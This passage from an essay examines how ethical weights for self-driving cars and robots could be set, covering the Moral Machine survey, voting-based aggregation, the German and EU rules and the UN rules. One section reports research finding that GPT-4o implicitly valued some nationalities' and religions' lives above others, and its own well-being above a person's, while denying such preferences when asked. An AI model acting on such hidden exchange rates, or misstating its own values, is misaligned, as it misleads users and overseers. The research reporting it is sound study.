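Huemer's solution turns the constraint back into a term in a sum, and a threshold can seem to do the same. Suppose a car may kill one uninvolved person only if this saves at least five others. If those others are already involved, a sum that counts an uninvolved death as 4.5 and any other death as 1 gives the same result. With four people ahead, swerving totals 4.5 and staying totals 4, so the car stays. With five people ahead, staying totals 5, so the car swerves.

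The two rules lead to different actions when the car can kill one uninvolved person to stop a runaway truck from killing two others who are also uninvolved. One death counts as 4.5 and two count as 9, so a car following the sum kills the one person. Under the threshold, it may not, because it would save only two people.

A programmer can make the sum agree with the threshold by weighting each death the car itself causes at 4.5 and every other death at 1. The totals are then 4.5 and 2, and the car leaves the one person alone. But this sum treats a death as worse because this car causes it, which contradicts utilitarianism. A weighted sum can therefore imitate the constraint, but only if the designers build that non-utilitarian judgment into the weights.

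Designers can also restrict which benefits count towards a threshold. They can specify that only saving lives may justify driving onto a pavement, however many parcels would otherwise arrive late. In a plain weighted sum, enough late parcels would outweigh harm to a pedestrian.

A limit on risk differs from a weight in another way, which matters in ordinary driving. Safe reinforcement learning, the field to which the 2025 driving planner belongs, commonly trains a system to collect as much reward as possible while keeping some expected cost below a limit. Many methods do this by turning the limit into a penalty and adjusting the penalty until the system meets the limit. Suppose a delivery robot has three speeds, and may cause at most 2 expected injuries per million hours:

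| Speed | Parcels per hour | Injuries per million hours, quiet street | The same, when schools close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Fast | 20 | 4 | 8 |

On the quiet street, the robot travels at medium speed under the limit. It does the same under a penalty of 2.5 parcels for each injury per million hours, because the slow, medium and fast speeds score 7.5, 11 and 10. When the schools close and the risks double, the robot has to slow down to stay within the limit. With the penalty still at 2.5, the scores become 5, 6 and 0, so the robot stays at medium speed and causes injuries at twice the permitted rate. The designers would have to raise the penalty above 3 to make it slow down.

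A limit therefore also sets an exchange rate between parcels and injuries, though the rate depends on the street. At slow speed, the robot delivers six fewer parcels an hour and prevents two injuries per million hours. If the limit were 1.9 instead of 2, even the slow speed would break it when the schools close, so the robot would have to stop delivering until the children had gone home.

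## Taking the values from human judgements and trained models

Designers who limit a delivery robot to 2 injuries per million hours have to choose that limit. Instead of choosing such numbers themselves, they could ask many people to judge particular cases and use software to find the numbers that best fit the answers. They could also leave decisions to a language model, which already tends to favour some outcomes over others because of its training.

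### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. A session has thirteen cases, each showing a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers. Each group has one to five characters from a list of twenty, which includes a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, an executive, a homeless person and a dog.

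The cases vary in nine ways: species, number of victims, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. There are about 26 million possible cases. The software combines these features at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions. For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared characters who had it than characters who did not. For age the difference was 0.49, so when people chose between young and old characters, they spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. People also tended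 to spare women, the fit and those of high status. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The western cluster contains North America and much of Europe; the eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan; and the southern consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the east than elsewhere and strongest in the south, where people also had a stronger preference for women and a weaker preference for humans over pets. A manufacturer could give its cars different weights in each region, but elderly pedestrians would then have less protection in some regions than in others.

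In countries with more economic inequality, people more strongly preferred to spare characters of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that daily encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that a country's norms may affect both its inequality and those preferences. In either case, a designer who took the weights from such a country would give the car a preference for high-status people that reflects the country's inequality.

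### Why 0.49 is not a weight

A choice between two deaths shows which one people would rather prevent, but not how much more they value one life than the other. Nearly everyone might save a 30-year-old instead of a 31-year-old if nothing else distinguished them, which would give a difference close to the maximum of 1, even though they value the two lives almost equally.

A group led by Rachel Freedman ran into this problem when they had 289 online workers compare eight types of kidney patient, then turned the answers into weights for breaking ties between equally large sets of transplants. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) object that a 0.9 probability of people preferring a young patient to an old one does not mean that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. To find that ratio, researchers would have to vary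 the number of people in each group until respondents could not decide, for example by asking whether they would save one child or two elderly people, then one child or three.

The average also hides how people disagree. Suppose half the visitors always spare the young and the other half think age should not matter, so their choices favour neither group. The young then survive in 75% of cases and the old in 25%, a difference of 0.50. Awad and colleagues found almost exactly this difference, so their average could come from a population in which half the people reject any weight for age.

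The Moral Machine website gave people no direct way to say that cars should treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which of two kinds of person a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Others could also choose to treat the two equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equality did so. About 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equality was the most popular answer in every comparison except the one between saving more people and saving fewer.

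Awad and colleagues replied that the third option was attractive partly because it left out the word "kill", and that it could equally have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection and had run a second study, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), although support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

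The reply also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their thirteen decisions, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for the young and for lawful pedestrians remained strong. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, even though the same people had favoured high-status characters in their decisions.

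This is good evidence that many visitors wanted cars to favour the young. But each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier clicks, so someone who saw her slider already close to "young" had a reason to leave it nearby. Starting points strongly influenced the shoppers with gift cards, and they may have influenced these visitors too. Awad and colleagues partly checked for this by looking only at people who moved a given slider, but a person can move a slider and still leave it close to where it started.

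There are two further reasons not to put the Moral Machine's results into a car. The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. Also, every death on the website is certain, whereas a planner mostly deals with small risks. A planner that gave children a higher weight would steer the car a little closer to an old woman whenever it passed between her and a child. Someone who would save the child if one of them had to die might still not want cars to do this every day.

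### Turning answers into votes

Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine's data to build a working decision rule, which they present as a form of voting. They describe each option as a list of 23 features, *x*, such as how many girls or elderly men would die and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter *i* has a list of weights, β*ᵢ*, and her score for an option is the weighted sum β*ᵢ* · *x* plus some random noise. The probability that she prefers option *x* to option *z* is then

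P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β*ᵢ* · (*x* − *z*))

where Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of 2 gives 98%. Software finds the weights that make each voter's actual answers most probable. Since a car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, the researchers average all the weights beforehand:

β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β*ₙ*) / *n*

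The car then takes the option with the highest β̂ · *x*. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a model of this kind describes society's preferences, this option wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this work. It sets out efficiency conditions for a good voting rule and finds that many rules meet them.

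Because of the proof, the car calculates a weighted sum at the crash instead of holding a vote. Gips's consequentialist robot would have done the same, except that the car's weights come from a website. Objections to adding up harms therefore also apply to the car. Suppose the averaged weights are −1 for a person's death and −0.15 for a dog's. Seven dogs' deaths then total −1.05, so the car kills the person to save the dogs. No visitor to the website judged such a case, because no group there had more than five members.

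The estimates for individual voters are also unreliable, because the average voter compared only about 14 pairs, too few to determine 23 weights precisely. In a simulation with only ten features, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to later work that improves the estimates by assuming voters resemble one another.

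Averaging scores can produce a result that most of the voters would reject. Suppose three voters choose between sparing a passenger and sparing a pedestrian. For two of them, sparing the passenger scores 0.9 higher, so they would choose it 82% of the time. For the third, sparing the pedestrian scores 3 higher, so she would choose the passenger only 0.1% of the time. The expected share of votes for the passenger is (82% + 82% + 0.1%) / 3 ≈ 54%, but the average difference in scores is (0.9 + 0.9 − 3) / 3 = −0.4, so the car spares the pedestrian. The third voter counts for more because her answers are more consistent, which may mean that she feels strongly or only that she follows a simple rule.

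Such conflicts seem to be rare. When Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged weights against votes drawn from the individual models, the two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but this test can't establish whether the individual models are right, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have said about the test cases.

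The method looks better in a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and were affected by the results, whereas most of the Moral Machine's visitors spent a few minutes playing a game.

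### What people expect of robots

The answers might also depend on whether people are judging a machine or a human. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) found that people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot about equally for either. They rated doing nothing as the more wrong choice for a robot, but making the sacrifice as the more wrong choice for a human.

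In this kind of dilemma, the utilitarian choice is also the only one that requires action, so a designer can't be sure that people who favour it want robots to be utilitarian. They may find it odd for a robot to stand by, since somebody built it to act.

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed this ambiguity with a case in which the rescuer acts either way. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, leaving all three far apart in the water. A lifeguard, either human or robot, has time to save either the two motorboaters or the fisherman. Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total, the researchers varied details such as how the robot looked and who was at fault. People judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people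 found the same pattern. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, people preferred the robot to save two.

In the first of these experiments, people rated the robot lower for saving the guilty pair, but did not rate the human lower for the same choice. So people seem to hold robots more strictly to whichever norm is most prominent in a case, and the number of lives is only one such norm. Read as a weight, the result implies that a guilty person's life counts for less than half of an innocent person's, because otherwise two would outweigh one. A rescue robot would have to identify who was drunk before it could apply this weight, and most participants would probably be surprised to learn that they had endorsed it.

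Sundvall and colleagues describe a similar difference for care robots. In earlier research by Michael Laakasuo and others, people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for forcing medication on a patient, but at least as favourably as the human when it refused to do so. This fits a constraint against forcing treatment on Clara better than it fits a weight on her dignity.

A robot's appearance can also affect how people judge it morally, though the evidence conflicts. Malle's group found in 2016 that people judged a human-looking robot much as they judged a human, while Laakasuo's group found that human-like facial features made people rate a robot's decisions as less moral. Designers who take their weights from such judgements might have to revise the weights when they change the robot's face.

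Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) studied artificial moral advisers, programs that tell people what they ought to do. Participants expected these programs to give more utilitarian advice than a human would, but had less trust in advisers, human or machine, that gave utilitarian advice. People's expectations about how robots will behave are therefore poor evidence of how they want robots to behave.

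### The social dilemma of self-driving cars

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found a related conflict in 2016. In their surveys, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians and wanted others to buy them, but preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller's argument for a compulsory setting starts from the same kind of dilemma.

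The survey answers therefore support two settings, depending on whether designers ask what cars in general should do or what the respondent would buy. A law could impose the harm-minimising setting, but participants disliked this, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that it might lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city. Self-driving cars that put their passengers first would kill 20 a year, and cars that minimise total harm would kill 15. If requiring harm-minimising cars delays the switch from human drivers by a year, 80 more people die during that year. The harm-minimising cars then save 5 people a year, so it takes 16 years to make up the loss. On these made-up numbers, a utilitarian who cared only about the next decade would let manufacturers sell the cars that put passengers first.

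The argument depends on people behaving as they told the researchers they would, but the questions were about cars that nobody could yet buy. Buyers may never learn how a car would act in a rare dilemma, or may care more about its price.

### Exchange rates that nobody chose

Designers who use a language model to make decisions may get a set of values they did not ask for. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these values. They gave each model two descriptions of the world, such as one in which the model receives a kayak and one in which global poverty falls by 10%, and asked it to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. They repeated each question several times with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

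For larger models, a single utility function explained most of the choices. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle like those of limited aggregation.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each group X:

U_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln *N* + *b*_X

Here *N* is the number of people, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants. Setting the utilities of two quantities equal gives their exchange rate. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as *N* American lives when ln *N* = 2.3, so *N* is about 10.

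That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They also found that, in the model's choices, one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives, and the model's own well-being was worth more than a middle-class American's. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

This method is better suited to finding a weight than the Moral Machine's percentages, because it varies the numbers on each side. But the logarithm makes the exchange rate very sensitive to small errors. In the example, an error of 0.7 in the gap between the two curves would double or halve the rate. If *a* were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would give a rate of about 100 to 1, and if *a* were 2, the rate would be only about 3 to 1.

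The curve also conflicts with utilitarianism, even when everyone has the same nationality. Going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10, so the additional 90 people together count only as much as the earlier 9. A robot that maximised expected utility on this curve would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and taking a gamble with equal chances of saving one person or a hundred. A utilitarian would take the gamble, because it saves 50.5 people on average.

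Language models can respond differently to trivial changes in a prompt, so there is reason to doubt that these numbers reflect stable values. Mazeika and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and placing the questions within long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

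That is more reassuring about the general ranking than about the exchange rates. The main list of outcomes ranges from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Rewording could leave the order of such a list almost unchanged and still shift the much smaller gap between saving a Japanese person and saving an American, and the exchange rate depends only on that gap.

The order of the options also affected the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as an expression of indifference, and averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. Their interpretation is plausible, but the questions offered no option to treat the two groups equally, and Bigman and Gray showed how much that option can change people's answers.

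It is also uncertain whether a robot running such a model would act on these exchange rates. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance would produce, but the utilities still leave many choices unexplained. The questions were also written, whereas a model steering a car would have to choose a path from camera images. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so a company that wants to use a current one would have to repeat the measurements, preferably by watching what the model does in simulated emergencies.

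### What people choose and what they could defend

On the Moral Machine, people's clicks favoured executives over homeless people, but when the same people used sliders to state their preferences, they most often chose to treat the two equally. Awad and colleagues think these users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their clicks. Bigman and Gray make a similar point about race, which the website left out. They argue that a forced choice between black and white pedestrians might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want cars to act on it.

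The slider answers come closer to what people would stand by, though nobody had challenged their views first. To find out what people would accept after argument, researchers would have to let them hear from those who would lose out, discuss the case and answer again. An elderly man might point out that he has paid for the roads all his life, and a parent might reply that a child has barely begun to live. Some people would change their minds, which would change the weights.

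Mazeika and colleagues try to replace a model's values with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a group of randomly selected people who normally discuss a question before they decide. In the simulation, a language model plays six citizens for each question, with ages, jobs and incomes from American census data, and each citizen votes. After training on the results, a small model agreed with the simulated majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. But the simulated citizens never discuss the question, so the small model learns another model's prediction of what people would say before discussing it.

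A judgement may be unjustified even if it survives discussion. Suppose everyone except the homeless still wanted cars to spare executives first, after hearing every argument. A homeless man could accept that he had been outvoted and still ask what about him makes his death matter less. The size of the majority is no answer to his question, just as the number of football viewers was no answer to Jones's objection.

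A defender of voting can reply that philosophers also rely on judgements about cases, and that there are far fewer philosophers than potential voters. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of judging a case correctly, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is wrong about 99.9% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong result more likely.

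Philosophers are no less prone to prejudice, but they treat a judgement about a case as something to test. Someone who would spare the executive has to name a relevant difference between him and the homeless man, and should give up the judgement if she can't find one. Software that fits weights to answers turns the judgement into a number without testing it. Designers could do some of this testing before fitting the weights, by removing features that nobody can defend using, such as social status. Some official rules already forbid cars to use any personal features.

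Surveys are much better evidence when people answer for themselves. If Clara says she would rather risk a fall than have a camera in her bathroom, that is a reason to leave the camera off, even if she can't defend her answer to anyone else. The designers would learn very little about what she is owed by asking a million strangers whether she should have the camera.

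## Who has the authority to set the values

Clara can decide for herself whether a camera films her bathroom, because the lost privacy and the risk of a fall are both hers. The weights a self-driving car gives to different people's risks also affect people outside the car. If a manufacturer counts risk to its passengers 1.5 times as heavily as risk to others, its cars will tend to pass slightly closer to cyclists, who did not agree to this weight and will probably never hear of it. The cyclists can object even if the weight is sensible, just as a tenant can object to a stranger redecorating his flat even if the result is good.

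The manufacturer, the owner, a regulator and the legislature could each claim the authority to choose.

### The manufacturer

The manufacturer knows the system best and can correct a bad weight with a software update. It also has to make many of the choices itself, because no law is likely to prescribe details such as the exponent γ in Geisslinger's planner, even though changing γ can put a different person in danger.

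But the manufacturer's customers are the people inside the car. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect market pressure to produce cars that put passengers first. A Mercedes representative once said the company's self-driving cars would do this. Gogoll and Müller doubt that manufacturers would agree on a common standard, because important carmakers are spread around the world and a standard that buyers dislike is especially hard to establish.

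### The owner's dial

Contissa and colleagues propose a dial that lets the passenger choose. It runs from altruistic, which always puts other people first, through impartial, which counts everyone equally, to egoistic, which always puts the passengers first. For uncertain cases they make the dial continuous. If *x* is the weight of a passenger's life, the weight of another person's life is

*y* = 1 − *x*

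The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the action with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. At the impartial setting of 0.5, the results are 0.25 for swerving and 0.35 for staying, so the car swerves. If the passenger turns the dial to 0.6, the results are 0.30 and 0.28, and the car stays on course. At 0.95, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, since 0.05 is less than 0.095. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this should be legal. They think each legal system should limit how far a setting can favour the passenger, and that a manufacturer should be liable if its dial goes beyond the limit.

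The main argument for the dial is that it gives the choice to someone whose own life is at stake. Many legal systems excuse a driver who harms someone else if that was the only way to save himself. A programmer is in no danger, so he may not have this defence. Contissa and colleagues think a passenger who set the dial could sometimes use it, though he might still owe compensation and would probably pay more for insurance. They also hope people will be more willing to use self-driving cars if they can choose a setting that fits their convictions.

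However, the pedestrian's life is also at stake, and she has no control over the dial. A higher insurance premium would compensate her family, but it would also let richer passengers buy priority over her. The comparison with an emergency is also doubtful, because we excuse the driver partly for being afraid and having no time to think, while someone who sets a dial beforehand has plenty of time.

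Letting owners choose their own settings may not serve even the owners. Gogoll and Müller argue that a selfish setting protects each owner, but that everyone is less safe when all owners choose it.

### One setting for every car

Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose one harm-minimising setting on all cars. Nobody could then gain by choosing a selfish setting, and pedestrians would face the same rule from every car. But a compulsory setting may put buyers off, as the surveys on passenger sacrifice suggest, and a mistake in it would affect every car at once. Gogoll and Müller also consider whether people would share cars, or even pay someone to ride along, because a car with more people in it gets more protection. They think it highly unlikely that people would pay for company.

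*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, either personal or mandatory. Without such settings, a planner that compares the risks to different people would still have to give those risks relative weights, and whoever writes the planner would set them.

A legislature has the best claim to impose a common setting, because pedestrians and cyclists, as well as car owners, can vote. It has to debate the choice in public, and voters can replace it. But a majority can use the law to move danger onto a minority. In the city with 50,000 permanent cyclists, the other 950,000 people could outvote them and adopt rule B, which doubles the cyclists' risk. Constitutional rights exist partly to limit what a majority may do in such cases.

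Legislatures write laws in general terms, but a robot's planning software needs numbers. A law that requires cars to reduce harm is compatible with minimising average risk, maximin and many mixtures of the two. A regulator can employ engineers to test these rules and revise them as evidence comes in, but voters did not elect its staff, and it depends on manufacturers for much of its information. A legislature could set the principles and leave the numbers to a regulator, but if the principles are vague, the regulator or the manufacturer will still make the moral choice.

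### The German ruling on hijacked aircraft

Germany has gone further than most countries in putting such principles into law, and its debate starts from a court case about aircraft. The Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down, both because the federal government lacked the power to use the military in this way and because shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their dignity.

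The court reasoned that the passengers would be helpless, and that the state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others. This would treat them as objects, which the German constitution forbids on the court's broadly Kantian view of dignity. The court rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last. It also rejected the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but may protect them only by constitutional means. Shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger and could end it.

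If the court's reasoning applies to self-driving cars, the state may not require a car to kill one person to save five. But the cases differ in at least two ways. An air force pilot would be shooting at particular people who would almost certainly die, whereas a legislature regulating cars sets a policy years in advance for people it cannot identify. The passengers on the plane also gain nothing from being shot down, whereas a road user might benefit from a rule that usually lowers her risk. The first difference matters less, because a law can violate someone's rights even if nobody can identify her when it passes.

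### The 2017 guidelines

In 2016 the German government appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the constitutional court. The commission published twenty guidelines in 2017. They give human life priority over animals and property, and prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Guideline 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same guideline, people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

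Guideline 9 seems both to forbid and to permit counting people, and the commission's explanation does not fully resolve this. The commission points out that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers program a car, and that a rule lowering everyone's risk equally would have been in the victims' interest too. But it refuses to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and describes killing by automated vehicles as wrong without exception. Where several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thought that minimising the number of victims might be permissible, though its members did not agree on this.

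One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish the people a car is already endangering from everyone else. If a car is sliding towards three people, counting may be allowed when the car can turn to hit only one of them, but may not be when it would have to turn towards a fourth person who was safe. This distinction matches the restriction that Hübner and White defend. It doesn't cover the case in which the car could turn towards a driver in the next lane, who was safe but also helps to create the risks of traffic.

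The commission warned against taking rules for cars from criminal law. In 1951 the German lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who sees a runaway freight car heading for a full passenger train and diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. But a court can decline to punish one person's decision in an emergency without accepting that the railway should program its points to do the same. According to guideline 8, a decision between one life and another depends so much on the particular situation that engineers cannot program it to be ethically unquestionable.

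### What Germany put into law

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which requires a self-driving vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must weigh their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system may not give people different weights based on their personal characteristics.

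The Act does not include the commission's ban on offsetting victims or its protection of uninvolved people, and it does not require a car to save the larger number of people. A 2022 decree added what became known as the "Mercedes rule", after the representative's remark. Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not treat those people's protection as less important than its occupants' protection.

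The lack of a rule on numbers in section 1e may be a reasonable response to the commission's disagreement, but it leaves manufacturers to decide whether a car should hit fewer people. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or two, all equally vulnerable and equally likely to die. One company could program its cars to hit the one, and another could program its cars to stay in their lane even if that means hitting the two. Both could argue that they comply with section 1e.

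### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Four points in its Annex II deal with dangerous situations:

- Point 2.1.1 requires the vehicle to detect the risk of a collision, brake or steer to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable, and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users.
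- Point 2.1.1.1 forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk.
- Point 2.1.1.2 forbids subordinating the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of people inside.
- Point 2.1.2 says that the vehicle's strategy should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, left these points unchanged. It changed some definitions and testing rules and added an annex on automated parking. While parking itself, a car may drive no faster than 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or is in its path. At such low speeds, lawmakers can require the car to stop in time, which removes most of the need to choose between victims.

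Applied to some of the weights that designers have considered, the four points seem to have these results:

| Weight or rule in an emergency | Result under Annex II |
|---|---|
| Count young people for more than old people | Not allowed |
| Count passengers 1.5 times | Not allowed |
| Count people outside the car 1.5 times | No explicit ban |
| Count cyclists twice because they are easily hurt | Probably allowed |
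| Steer towards the smaller group | Unclear |

The second row rules out every setting of the ethical dial above 0.5 but could allow the altruistic half. The ban on subordination may also apply to a car that counts everyone equally but measures their injuries badly. Pickering and Burnham's simulated car gave each person the same weight, but its injury scale probably understated harm to pedestrians, so it favoured its passengers.

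Points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.2 can conflict. An eighty-year-old woman is more likely than a thirty-year-old man to die from the same impact, so her age is part of her vulnerability. If a car estimates a 60% chance of death for her and 30% for him, a harm-minimising rule makes it steer towards him. An engineer could say the car weighs both lives equally and uses age only to predict injuries, but the man could answer that it chose him because he is young. Geisslinger's planner avoids the problem by ignoring age, but therefore underestimates the danger to older people.

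These points also apply only to emergencies. For ordinary driving, the regulation requires the vehicle to keep appropriate distances, behave in ways that reduce risk, and give human life the highest priority. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a comparable human-driven vehicle would pose. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers kill six vehicle occupants and one cyclist, and automated vehicles kill three occupants and two cyclists. Total deaths fall from seven to five, so the automated vehicles seem to pass this test although the risk to cyclists has doubled.

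### Whether the rules forbid counting people

The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics does not forbid a car from counting them, because the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. A car that avoids two people and hits one can treat all three as equally important. The equality rules therefore fit utilitarianism quite well.

The four points don't settle what the requirement to "minimise risks" means. It could be read as requiring the car to count the people each option endangers, since endangering fewer people usually lowers the total risk. It could also mean reducing the danger to each person as far as possible without choosing between them. A German court might interpret the points in the light of the 2006 ruling, but a court elsewhere in Europe might not.

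### The United Nations rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, according to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, depends on national action. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, explains that each participating country follows its own process for putting such a regulation into law, and may conclude that it cannot.

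The draft global regulation addressed unavoidable harm. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement that the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity" when it cannot avoid a collision. This clearly covers braking before an impact. It is less clear whether it covers turning away from two people to hit one, because "severity" could mean the number of victims or how badly each is hurt.

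Another sentence in the draft says that the system's driving must not cause a collision. A pedestrian on the pavement could argue that this protects her, since a car that swerved into her would cause a collision she would otherwise have escaped. The manufacturer could reply that some collision was unavoidable and that hitting her was the less severe one. The two sentences alone are not enough to settle which of them is right.

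Both UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in use and a "safety case" than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach suits fast-changing technology, but much then depends on what the manufacturer sets out to prove.

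China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that her country's regulation is based on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard sets an overall level of safety, but the comparison with a careful driver is of limited help in choosing whom to hit. In the United States, NHTSA asked for comments in July 2026 on topics for new voluntary guidance. The topics listed by GlobalAutoRegs include roadworks, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, but none is specifically about choosing between people.

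### The duty to protect life

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair thinks lawmakers should decide whether a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting one of two groups must hit the smaller one. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, requires states to refrain from killing and to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers. Kirchmair argues that a state that lets cars hit the larger group allows people to die whom it could have saved, while a state that requires them to hit the smaller group shares responsibility for those deaths. The state has to justify either policy, and if it sets no rule, it leaves the decision to private companies.

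In his view, article 2 neither requires nor forbids cars to minimise deaths, but the duty to protect life may favour doing so. He stresses that cars compare probabilities of harm and that a death is rarely certain. He also describes all road users as a "hazard community", whose members could prefer a rule that saves the larger group if they chose before knowing which group they would be in. He suggests that the duty might support protecting the larger group even if someone in the smaller one is almost certain to die.

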